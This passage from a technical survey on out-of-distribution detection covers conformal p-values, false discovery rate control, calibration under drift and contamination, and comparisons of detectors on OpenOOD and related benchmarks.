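| 0.2 | 0.40 | 12.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The darker input has the lower density and looks more novel when density is measured in $x$, but the brighter one does when it is measured in $y$, even though the inputs are the same and can be recovered exactly from either representation. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same input does not change, because the change of scale divides both densities by the same factor. Zero densities also stay zero, so a perfect model of non-overlapping distributions would not have this problem.

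Whoever builds a detector must also choose its level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that tracks individual breeds may give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability it gives each cat breed. Dogs would then look more novel than cats, even though a detector meant to find other animals should treat both as familiar.

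### Assumptions that make detection possible

The most useful assumption for post-hoc detectors is that ID and OOD inputs are well separated in the network's feature space. Garov and Chaudhuri consider this plausible for suitably trained networks and many popular benchmarks. But their guarantee requires knowing the size of the separation in advance, which is impossible from ID data alone. Even when the images themselves are well separated, the network may give them similar feature vectors, as some classifiers do with an airplane and a cat.

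Another option is to specify the likely OOD inputs. Engineers can then train a classifier to distinguish them from ID inputs, which amounts to estimating the ratio of OOD density to ID density. If training uses equal numbers of each and the classifier accurately gives an input an 80% probability of being OOD, the ratio is 4. The estimate applies to the outliers used in training, which helps explain why outlier exposure works best when those outliers match the ones the network later encounters.

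A detector can test whether a whole stream of data has changed by examining inputs in batches. The single-input theorem does not apply to batches, but a batch test may not identify which inputs are new. Limiting false alarms is easier because it requires only ID data and no assumptions about the OOD inputs.

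## Guarantees on the rate of false alarms

Engineers can limit a detector's false alarm rate without knowing anything about the OOD inputs it will receive. They need a calibration set of ID examples held out from training, and later ID inputs must come from the same source as those examples. Conformal inference then converts any novelty score into a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is rarely small for ID inputs.

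### Exchangeability and the conformal p-value

A collection of random inputs is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are not independent, because no card can appear twice, but they are still exchangeable. A year of uploads to the cat-and-dog app would not be exchangeable if the photographs became darker every winter.

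Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the calibration examples and $S$ the novelty score. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(X_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

An input's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, divided by one plus the total number of calibration scores. If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's, its p-value is 5/100, or 0.05.

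If the new input is ID and exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has exactly a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. In general, the probability that an ID input has a p-value of $t$ or less is at most $t$. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they make false alarms rarer.

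This argument doesn't depend on how the detector computes its score. A detector that gave each input a random number would flag 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. The density model that assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to the clothing images it was trained on would also stay within the 5% limit, but it would probably miss almost every digit.

The calibration examples have to be separate from the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so those images get lower novelty scores. If the detector were calibrated on them, new ID images would look novel by comparison, and it would flag too many.

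### The false discovery rate

A low false-alarm rate is not enough when OOD inputs are rare, since most flags can still be wrong, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this problem directly. It is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when the detector flags nothing:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false flags}}{\max(1, \text{all flags})}\right]$$

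The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which takes a batch of $m$ p-values and a target rate $\alpha$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$.
3. Flag the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch of ten inputs has four small p-values, 0.004, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.038, and the rest are above 0.2. At a target of 10%, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is over its limit, but the procedure still flags all four inputs because the fourth is under its limit.

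The limits come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If all $m$ inputs were ID, about $mt$ of them would have p-values of $t$ or less. If $k$ inputs do have p-values that low, the estimated share of false flags is $mt/k$, and the procedure chooses the largest threshold that keeps this share within $\alpha$. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, every flag is false, so controlling the FDR at 10% means the detector flags one or more inputs in at most 10% of such batches.

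Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, because every input in the batch is compared with the same calibration examples. If those examples have unusually low scores, all the p-values in the batch are too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) showed that the p-values of any two ID inputs have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$. It also proved that the dependence is positive regression dependence, under which the procedure remains valid. The FDR is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of the batch that is ID. For a batch that is 90% ID, a target of 10% gives an FDR of at most 9%.

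Other procedures, such as Fisher's combination test, are less robust to correlations between p-values. Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of the p-values in a batch to judge whether the batch contains any outliers. The correlation between any two p-values is tiny, but a large batch has many pairs, and their effects add up. Bates and colleagues calculated that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 20.5% of the time. They also derived a correction.

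### The average and the calibration set in hand

The 5% limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and the rate with that set may exceed 5%. For a detector with continuous scores, the false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a $\text{Beta}(\ell, n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. The table shows what this implies for a target of 5%.

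| Calibration examples | Average false-alarm rate | Rate that one calibration set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 7.9% |
| 999 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 5.3% |

Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values with a stronger guarantee. With a probability of, say, 90% over the choice of calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid for that set at every threshold at once. But the adjustment makes the p-values larger. With 1,000 calibration examples, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

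The experiment measured the loss of power, which is the share of outliers that the detector catches. It simulated many users, each with a separate training and calibration set, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a correction for the share of ID inputs. The target FDR was 20%, and outliers made up 10% of each test set. The scores came from isolation forests, which are collections of random decision trees, not from neural networks.

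| Dataset | FDR at the 90th percentile of users, ordinary | FDR at the 90th percentile of users, adjusted | Average power, ordinary | Average power, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the digits data, the ordinary p-values had an average FDR of 20.2%, almost exactly on target, but a tenth of users had an FDR of 26.6% or more. The adjustment fixed this but reduced power by more than three-quarters. On the shuttle data, it hardly reduced power at all.

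### How many calibration examples are enough

A conformal p-value computed from $n$ calibration examples cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, however strange the input, and this can stop the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from flagging anything. Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration examples, 1,000 inputs to test and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To flag $k$ inputs, the procedure requires the $k$-th smallest p-value to be at most $0.1k/1000$, which is less than 0.01 unless $k$ is at least 100. The procedure therefore flags either no inputs or at least 100.

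If 50 of the 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector ranks all of them above every ID input, they all get a p-value of 0.01, and so do 9 or 10 (about 1%) of the 950 ID inputs. That is about 60 inputs, fewer than the 100 required, so the procedure would typically flag nothing even though the detector's ranking is perfect. With 999 calibration examples, the minimum number of flags drops to 10, and the procedure would flag all 50 OOD inputs along with about five ID inputs. With 9,999 examples, the minimum drops to one.

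In *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) recommend a calibration set of more than $m/\alpha$ examples if nothing is known about how many flags to expect, or more than $m/(\alpha M)$ if there will very probably be at least $M$ flags.

Splitting off a calibration set also leaves fewer examples for training. *Full conformal novelty detection* (2025) avoids the split by using all the data with e-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 for an ID input. It reports high power even with small reference sets, including in a test on ordinary and malicious prompts for language models.

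### Learning from the unlabeled test inputs

A detector trained only on ID examples has no information about which differences matter. If a batch of test inputs contains outliers, however, the batch itself holds that information, even without labels. AdaDetect, the method that Marandon and colleagues proposed, uses it in the following way:

1. Split the ID examples into a training part and a calibration part.
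2. Mix the calibration part with the unlabeled test inputs.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the training part from the mixture.
4. Use the predicted probability of belonging to the mixture as the novelty score.
5. Compute p-values from the calibration scores and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

OOD inputs occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. The guarantee holds even though the calibration examples also help train the classifier, which would normally break it. During training, every member of the mixture has the same label and nothing marks which are calibration examples, so ID test inputs and calibration examples remain exchangeable.

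The method approximates the ratio of OOD density to ID density, the best score for ranking inputs. If a share $\gamma$ of the mixture is OOD, the ratio that the classifier learns is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \gamma\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} = 1-\gamma+\gamma\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}.$$

This rises with the density ratio, so the ID examples in the mixture don't change the ideal ranking, but they make that ranking harder to learn, especially when $\gamma$ is small.

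Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on images of handwritten digits, with 4s as the ID data and 9s as the outliers. Each run used 5,000 ID examples and 1,000 test images, of which 100 were 9s, and the target FDR was 10%. A convolutional network trained only on 4s detected 3% of the 9s. AdaDetect with a convolutional network detected 93%, and on average 9% of its flags were false.

The choice of classifier mattered as much as the use of unlabeled data. AdaDetect caught only 3% of the 9s with a random forest and 1% with a simpler neural network. On the shuttle data, the same kind of random forest caught 99% of outliers, while an isolation forest trained only on ID examples caught 45%. All of these detectors kept the FDR within the target, so the guarantee could not be used to tell which ones were useful.

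AdaDetect must train a classifier on a batch of inputs before it can flag any of them. Marandon and colleagues warn that when outliers are very sparse, a simpler detector trained only on ID data may do better. The results also depend on the random split, so a careless researcher could try several splits and report the best one.

### Using known outliers

Engineers who have examples of known outliers, such as confirmed frauds in a bank's records, can train a classifier to separate them from ID examples and compute conformal p-values from its output. The false-alarm guarantee depends only on the ID calibration examples, so it holds even if future outliers are quite different from the known ones.

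This approach does not always have the most power. In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (2022), Liang, Sesia and Sun found that a model trained only on ID data can be much better at separating outliers, especially when the data have many dimensions and labeled outliers are few. Their method computes two preliminary p-values for each input, one against ID examples and one against known outliers. For example, two transactions might both have a p-value of 0.04 against ordinary transactions. If the first has a p-value of 0.6 against known frauds and the second 0.01, the first looks much more like a fraud. The method combines the two p-values and recalibrates the result into a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the input is ID.

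Liang, Sesia and Sun's method can also choose automatically among many models. They showed that trying every model and keeping the one that flags the most inputs leads to far too many false alarms, so their method accounts for this selection during calibration. In tests on image data, it often had nearly as much power as the best single model, chosen using the true labels, and sometimes had more. Bates and colleagues' proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't directly cover the method's p-values, so Liang, Sesia and Sun controlled the FDR with another procedure.

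### Missed outliers and uneven false alarms

None of these guarantees limits the number of misses. A detector that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 5% of OOD inputs if their distribution is of the undetectable kind described in the impossibility theorems. Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, the miss rate can vary widely between kinds of OOD input, as it did for ODIN.

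The limit on false alarms also applies to ID inputs as a whole, not to each kind of input. If 2% of the app's ordinary uploads show hairless cats, the detector could flag every one of them and still keep its overall false-alarm rate below 5%. Localized p-values are one way to account for differences between inputs, but they lose the positive dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure relies on. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) restores control of the FDR with a different calibration step.

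### When ID data drift

Exchangeability fails when ID inputs change after calibration. Suppose the novelty scores of ID inputs follow a standard Gaussian, so a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If worse lighting then raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 12.6%, and if it raises them by a full standard deviation, the rate becomes 26%. The p-values alone are not enough to tell whether ID inputs have changed or real outliers have become more common.

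A change in the mix of sources has a similar effect. Marandon and colleagues note that p-values can become invalid when ID inputs come from several distributions, and suggest treating those distributions as one mixture. That works only if the calibration and test data contain inputs from each distribution in the same proportions.

If engineers know how the ID inputs have changed, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration examples. The weight $w(x)$ is the new ID density at $x$ divided by the old one. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the weighted p-value, which for a score that rises with novelty is

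$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S(X_i) \ge S(x)\}}{w(x) + \sum_i w(X_i)}.$$

For example, suppose 80% of ID photographs were taken by day when the engineers collected the calibration set, but only 50% are now. If nothing else has changed, day photographs have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night photographs a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The calibration set has 79 day and 20 night photographs, and one of the day photographs and five of the night ones score at least as high as a new night photograph. The new photograph's ordinary p-value is 7/100, or 0.07. Its weighted p-value is 15.6/101.9, or 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 would no longer flag it.

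The correction does not work for ID inputs of a kind that the calibration distribution never produces, such as photographs taken in snow when every calibration photograph was taken in summer. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, states this limitation and shows that weighting restores control of false flags in one shift scenario.

Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, and outliers can distort the estimate. If they compare calibration examples with recent uploads, and many of those uploads are rabbits, the estimated weight of a rabbit will be very large. In the example above, an input with a weight of 50 would have a p-value of at least 0.33 whatever its novelty score, so the correction would hide the inputs that the detector should flag. The weights have to describe the change in ID inputs alone, which is difficult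 to measure without labels.

Weighting also makes the FDR harder to control. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains that weighted p-values lose positive regression dependence, and points to weighted conformalized selection as a replacement for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. *Almost Controlled* (2026) examines how the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure itself behaves with weighted p-values. Its analysis starts from the fact that the p-values of different test inputs are independent once the calibration set is fixed.

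### Contaminated calibration data

Calibration sets collected from real use may contain unnoticed outliers, which usually make a detector flag too few inputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration examples are outliers of the same kind as those in later inputs, and the detector ranks every outlier above every ID input. At a threshold of 0.05, it raises no false alarms but catches only about half of the new outliers, because the other half rank below too many of the calibration outliers.

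Contamination can also increase the false-alarm rate if the detector gives outliers lower scores than ID inputs. In the same calibration set, 100 low-scoring outliers would increase the p-value's denominator but not its numerator, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 5.5%.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration examples is a poor remedy, because some of them are unusual but genuine ID inputs. If an engineer deletes the top 50 from a clean set of 1,000, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.05 almost doubles, to 9.7%. Having people check the suspicious examples and remove only confirmed outliers requires some labeling, but it recovers power with much less risk of extra false alarms.

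### Data streams

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values in a batch before it can flag any input. A detector that has to respond to each input as it arrives needs an online procedure, which sets each threshold using only past decisions. LORD++ and SAFFRON are established examples.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) considers streams in which someone reveals the correct answer after each decision, for use in later decisions. In an illustration with 20 CIFAR-10 images, its method made eight discoveries, one of them false, while LORD++, SAFFRON and a version of LORD that also uses feedback made none. Twenty images are too few to estimate an error rate, and providing the feedback would take a lot of work in practice. For the cat-and-dog app, a person would have to check every upload, including those the detector had accepted.

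## Comparisons of detectors on standard benchmarks

Limiting a detector's false alarms does not determine how many OOD inputs it will catch, so researchers measure that on collected outliers. The result depends on which outliers they collect, and for years each group chose its own. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test data in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some papers used images with obvious artifacts, which made detection trivial. The first version of *OpenOOD* had tested 35 methods on shared benchmarks, but some of the outlier classes it supplied for training also appeared in its test sets.

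### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 tests about 40 methods under the same conditions on four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Each has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. For the two ImageNet datasets, the near group consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images). The far group contains photographs from iNaturalist, textures and the varied OpenImage-O collection. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a set of scenes because they showed ID classes.

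Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the percentile in ASH. ODIN and some other detectors were tuned on samples of the test outliers, which makes their results look better than they would be in use. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation outliers from classes that do not appear in the test sets. This is fairer, but the validation outliers for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that collection is one of the far-OOD test sets. Engineers who have no outliers could not tune a detector this way.

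For the three smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results. Across the CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC was 0.2 percentage points for nearest neighbors and 2.4 for the Mahalanobis score. For ImageNet-1K, they tested post-hoc detectors on a single pretrained ResNet-50, so we cannot tell whether a one-point gap between detectors would remain after retraining.

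### Post-hoc results

The table gives AUROC in percent for ten of the detectors described earlier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
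| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbors | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |

A detector that does well on CIFAR-10 can be a poor choice for ImageNet-1K. Nearest neighbors has the highest near-OOD AUROC of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it falls five points behind the plain softmax score. ASH is the worst of the ten on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K.

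Progress has also been uneven. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on the softmax score by more than ten points for far-OOD images but only about two for near-OOD images. ASH still rates a random near-OOD image as less novel than a random ID image about 22% of the time.

### Why the rankings change

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K tests use different images and different networks, so the table alone doesn't show which caused the reversal. For ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, as they did for CIFAR-10. ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 was 82.4%, compared with 81.6% for nearest neighbors, whereas on CIFAR-10 ASH was 15 points behind. Changing the dataset can therefore remove most of the difference between the two detectors without using a larger type of network.

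A detector's performance also depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 with either of two vision transformers, ASH and ReAct performed much worse, while the relative Mahalanobis distance improved. The transformers classified ID images more accurately (about 81% compared with 76%) but had no clear advantage in detection.

Training can matter as much as the choice of score. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, a larger gain than switching from the softmax score to ASH on the original network. But training that improves classification can make detection worse. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that newer versions of the networks in the torchvision software library were more accurate on ID images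 but significantly worse at detecting OOD ones.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* showed how much rankings depend on the data. Tajwar and colleagues compared the softmax score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, without tuning on outliers. With the full training sets, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs. With a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on only three. They attribute its decline to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. For a network with 512 features, the matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries.

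They also built two small artificial datasets to show that neither approach is better in general. In both, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbor classifier label every ID point correctly:

- In the first dataset, the OOD points are far from the ID points and from the boundary between the classes. The linear classifier is more confident about them than about the ID points, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%.
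- In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary, and a few stray ID points lie close to them. The softmax score now has an AUROC of 100%. Distance has an AUROC of 32.5%, because the stray points make the outliers look familiar.

Even standardized comparisons can give conflicting results. Tajwar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score beat the softmax score on 14 of 16 dataset pairs, all of which used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers as the ID data. Zhang and colleagues found it worse than the softmax score on average on both CIFAR datasets, and by more than 20 points for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100. The two studies used different networks and outliers, and a count of wins doesn't measure how large each win is.

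### Choosing a detector without outliers

If rankings depend on the network, measurements of the network might predict which detectors will work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried this with 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They measured how tightly each class's feature vectors cluster around their mean, how evenly the class means are spread, and how well those means line up with the weights of the final layer. They trained a simple model on these measurements from VGG-13 networks to shortlist promising detectors, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks.

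Each shortlist was scored by its regret, the gap between the best detector on the list and the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlists reduced average regret by 55% for near-OOD images, 75% for a middle group and 80% for far-OOD images.

These figures overstate the practical benefit, because each list contained about eight detectors and an engineer without outliers to test on would not know which was best. A random list of the same size also reduces regret, by about 30%, 61% and 44% for the three groups. The measurements therefore helped, but much of the gain came from listing eight detectors instead of one. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that random lists did about as well as predicted ones.

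### Counting altered images as familiar

The results so far use ID test images that closely resemble the training images. Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call full-spectrum tests, in which covariate-shifted images of known classes count as ID. For ImageNet-1K, they added images with corruptions such as blur, images in other styles such as drawings, and a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected to match ImageNet. A good detector should accept all of these and still flag images of new classes.

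Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD images. MOS, a training method that arranges classes into broader groups, lost the least, but it started at only 72.9% and fell to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result was 69.7%, from the SHE detector on a network trained with AugMix.

These averages pool about 50,000 altered images with 45,000 ordinary ID images, which obscures how novel the altered ones looked. Because AUROC for a pooled group is the weighted average of AUROC for its parts, the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC on the altered images alone works out to about 47%. Drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes therefore tended to score as slightly more novel than objects from new classes.

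Zhang and colleagues consider such flags undesirable, but by the same calculation the network classified only about 35% of the altered images correctly. If flags are meant to prevent mistakes, many of these were useful.

### Results since 2023

All of these OpenOOD results date from 2023. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), opened in June of that year, and researchers can ask its maintainers to add new methods. By June 2026, the *OpenOOD* code repository listed more than 60 methods, including SCALE and AdaSCALE, although v1.5 was still its latest release. ASH's scores in the table are therefore not the current record.

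The detector that ranks first on one benchmark may not do so on other datasets or models. In more recent tests, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that on their smaller datasets, Mahalanobis++ usually beat the original Mahalanobis score but rarely ranked among the leaders. On ImageNet, it ranked first among the 22 scores in 34% of cases, more often than any other. They also cite results from 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, where none of 21 post-hoc detectors was best for every recipe.

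### CLIP and class names

CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text from the web. It has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. It can therefore classify images without any labeled examples:

1. Put each class name into a phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", and compute the vector $v_k$ of the phrase.
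2. Compute the vector $u(x)$ of the image.
3. Use the cosine similarity between $u(x)$ and each $v_k$ as the logit for class $k$.
4. Divide the logits by a temperature $T$ and apply softmax.

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(u(x),\,v_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u(x),\,v_j)/T}}$$

The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit then work as before. Suppose $T$ is 0.01 and a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.28 to the cat phrase and 0.22 to the dog phrase. Its top probability is 99.8%. A photograph of an airplane with similarities of 0.17 and 0.16 has a top probability of 73%. Its maximum logit is also lower, so both scores rank it as more novel than the cat.

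The class names define what counts as familiar, so engineers can change this by editing the list. They could also add names for likely outliers, such as "rabbit" and "screenshot". This would work like the added class described earlier but would need no pictures of the outliers, though someone would still have to think of the right names.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier of the same size. CLIP was substantially better at detecting far-OOD images in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. They caution that most existing detectors do not work with this form of CLIP, so better detectors might change these results.

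### DINOv2 features

DINOv2 learns from images without labels or captions. Because it has no classes, Zhang and colleagues trained only a final layer on its fixed features to recognize the ImageNet-1K classes. This classifier beat the ordinary one on ID accuracy and on every detection test, including those with near-OOD images.

One plausible reason is that an ordinary classifier needs only the features that separate its training classes. Wings don't help a network tell cats from dogs, so it may not learn to represent them. DINOv2's training doesn't depend on a list of classes, so its features may keep details that distinguish an unfamiliar object from all the familiar ones. However, DINOv2 was also trained on far more images, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Li and colleagues found limits to what larger models and more data can fix.

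### Language models

OpenOOD v1.5 contains no text, and Zhang and colleagues leave language tasks to a future version, so its rankings may not carry over to language models. What a score means also depends on how the model is used. A language model fine-tuned to label film reviews has classes, logits and feature vectors, so all the post-hoc detectors can be applied to it.

A model that generates text has no list of topics to compare an input with, but it assigns a probability to any passage, so a detector could flag passages with low probability. This is the density score again, with the same weaknesses. A passage that repeats one common phrase many times can get a high probability even if nobody writes that way. An ordinary sentence can get a low one because it is full of rare names.

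### What counts as new to a web-scale model

In the CLIP tests, an image is "out-of-distribution" if it belongs to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even if CLIP's training data included similar objects. CLIP was trained on web images, which probably included many plants and textures, and that may be why it can detect that they match none of the class names. The tests measure whether CLIP can reject images outside a chosen list of classes, which is what the makers of the cat-and-dog app need, but not whether it can detect images unlike those it was trained on.

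Testing out-of-distribution detection requires outliers that the model did not train on, and researchers cannot confirm this if the training data are secret. Even when the data are public, the outliers may not be new to the model. SSB-hard is drawn from ImageNet-21K, which is often used for pretraining, so some pretrained models may have already seen its images.

### From novelty to error

The benchmarks above reward a detector for identifying new classes, whereas the people who use one often want to know when the network is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

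$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. Unlike the ID distribution, the scope depends on the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, widens the scope to inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate. This suits tasks where answers can be slightly off without being dangerous.

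An example from Guérin and colleagues shows how far novelty and error can diverge. They brightened CIFAR-10 images by increasing amounts and measured a ResNet-34's accuracy. Suppose a test contains 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened images, and a perfect OOD detector flags exactly the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of flagged images the network got wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
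|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 91% |

The detector has an AUROC of 100% for novelty in every row. At a factor of 2, though, four of every five answers it discards are correct. It also misses the 63 errors on the original images, where accuracy was 93.7%.

Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors with 27 OOD datasets and two types of network. They concluded that very good results on OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that the best detector of outliers is not necessarily the best detector of errors. They also found that detectors improved when training examples that the network misclassified were left out. The feature vector of a dog image that the network mistakes for a cat, for example, is a poor guide to what a typical dog looks like.

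### Measuring undetected errors

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues proposed a common measure for all methods that aim to catch mistakes. AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is not enough, because some methods change which mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 70% on a classifier's errors, and a new training method adds an equal number of errors that are all perfectly detectable. AUROC rises to about 85%, although the classifier is worse.

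One measure for comparing detectors is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so a lower value is better.

If a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong and the detector ranks that input as the most novel, the error rates when the detector accepts one, two, three and four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Their average, the AURC, is 0.06. If the detector ranks the input as the second most novel, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. AURC falls when the classifier makes fewer errors or the detector ranks them as more novel.

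Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields that had mostly been tested separately. Besides new classes, their tests included corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and tissue slides and wildlife photographs from new sources. The maximum softmax probability performed best overall. Several years of gains on novelty benchmarks had therefore not produced a better general detector of errors, though other methods may be better for particular kinds of shift.

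Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier later found a clearer division of labor. They trained networks with several methods on four small or medium-sized datasets and grouped scores whose differences were not statistically significant. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting errors on ID images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For new classes, other scores led:

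| Inputs to detect | Leading scores, convolutional network | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID errors | softmax-based | softmax-based |
| Near-OOD | energy, maximum logit | no single family |
| Far-OOD | scores based on feature geometry | mainly scores based on feature residuals |

Softmax and energy treat uncertainty between known classes in opposite ways, which explains part of this pattern. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives a fluffy puppy high logits for both classes, the top probability is low, which correctly indicates that the answer may be wrong, but the energy is also low, which makes the puppy look familiar.

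The more useful score therefore depends on where the mistakes come from. If 1% of 100,000 uploads show rabbits and the rest show cats and dogs, which the classifier labels with 95% accuracy, it will make 1,000 errors on rabbits and 4,950 on cats and dogs. A detector that flagged every rabbit and nothing else would catch only 17% of the errors. If half the uploads showed rabbits, the same detector would catch 95%.

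## Audits of the benchmarks and of reproducibility

A detector's benchmark score depends partly on the test images. If the outliers for the cat-and-dog classifier include photographs of dogs, a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. Researchers who checked the standard test sets found this fault and several others, and some of the faults changed which detectors scored best.

### Familiar objects among the outliers

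Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, took 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and checked them for objects from ImageNet-1K's thousand classes. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The table shows most of their results.

| Test set | Contents | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
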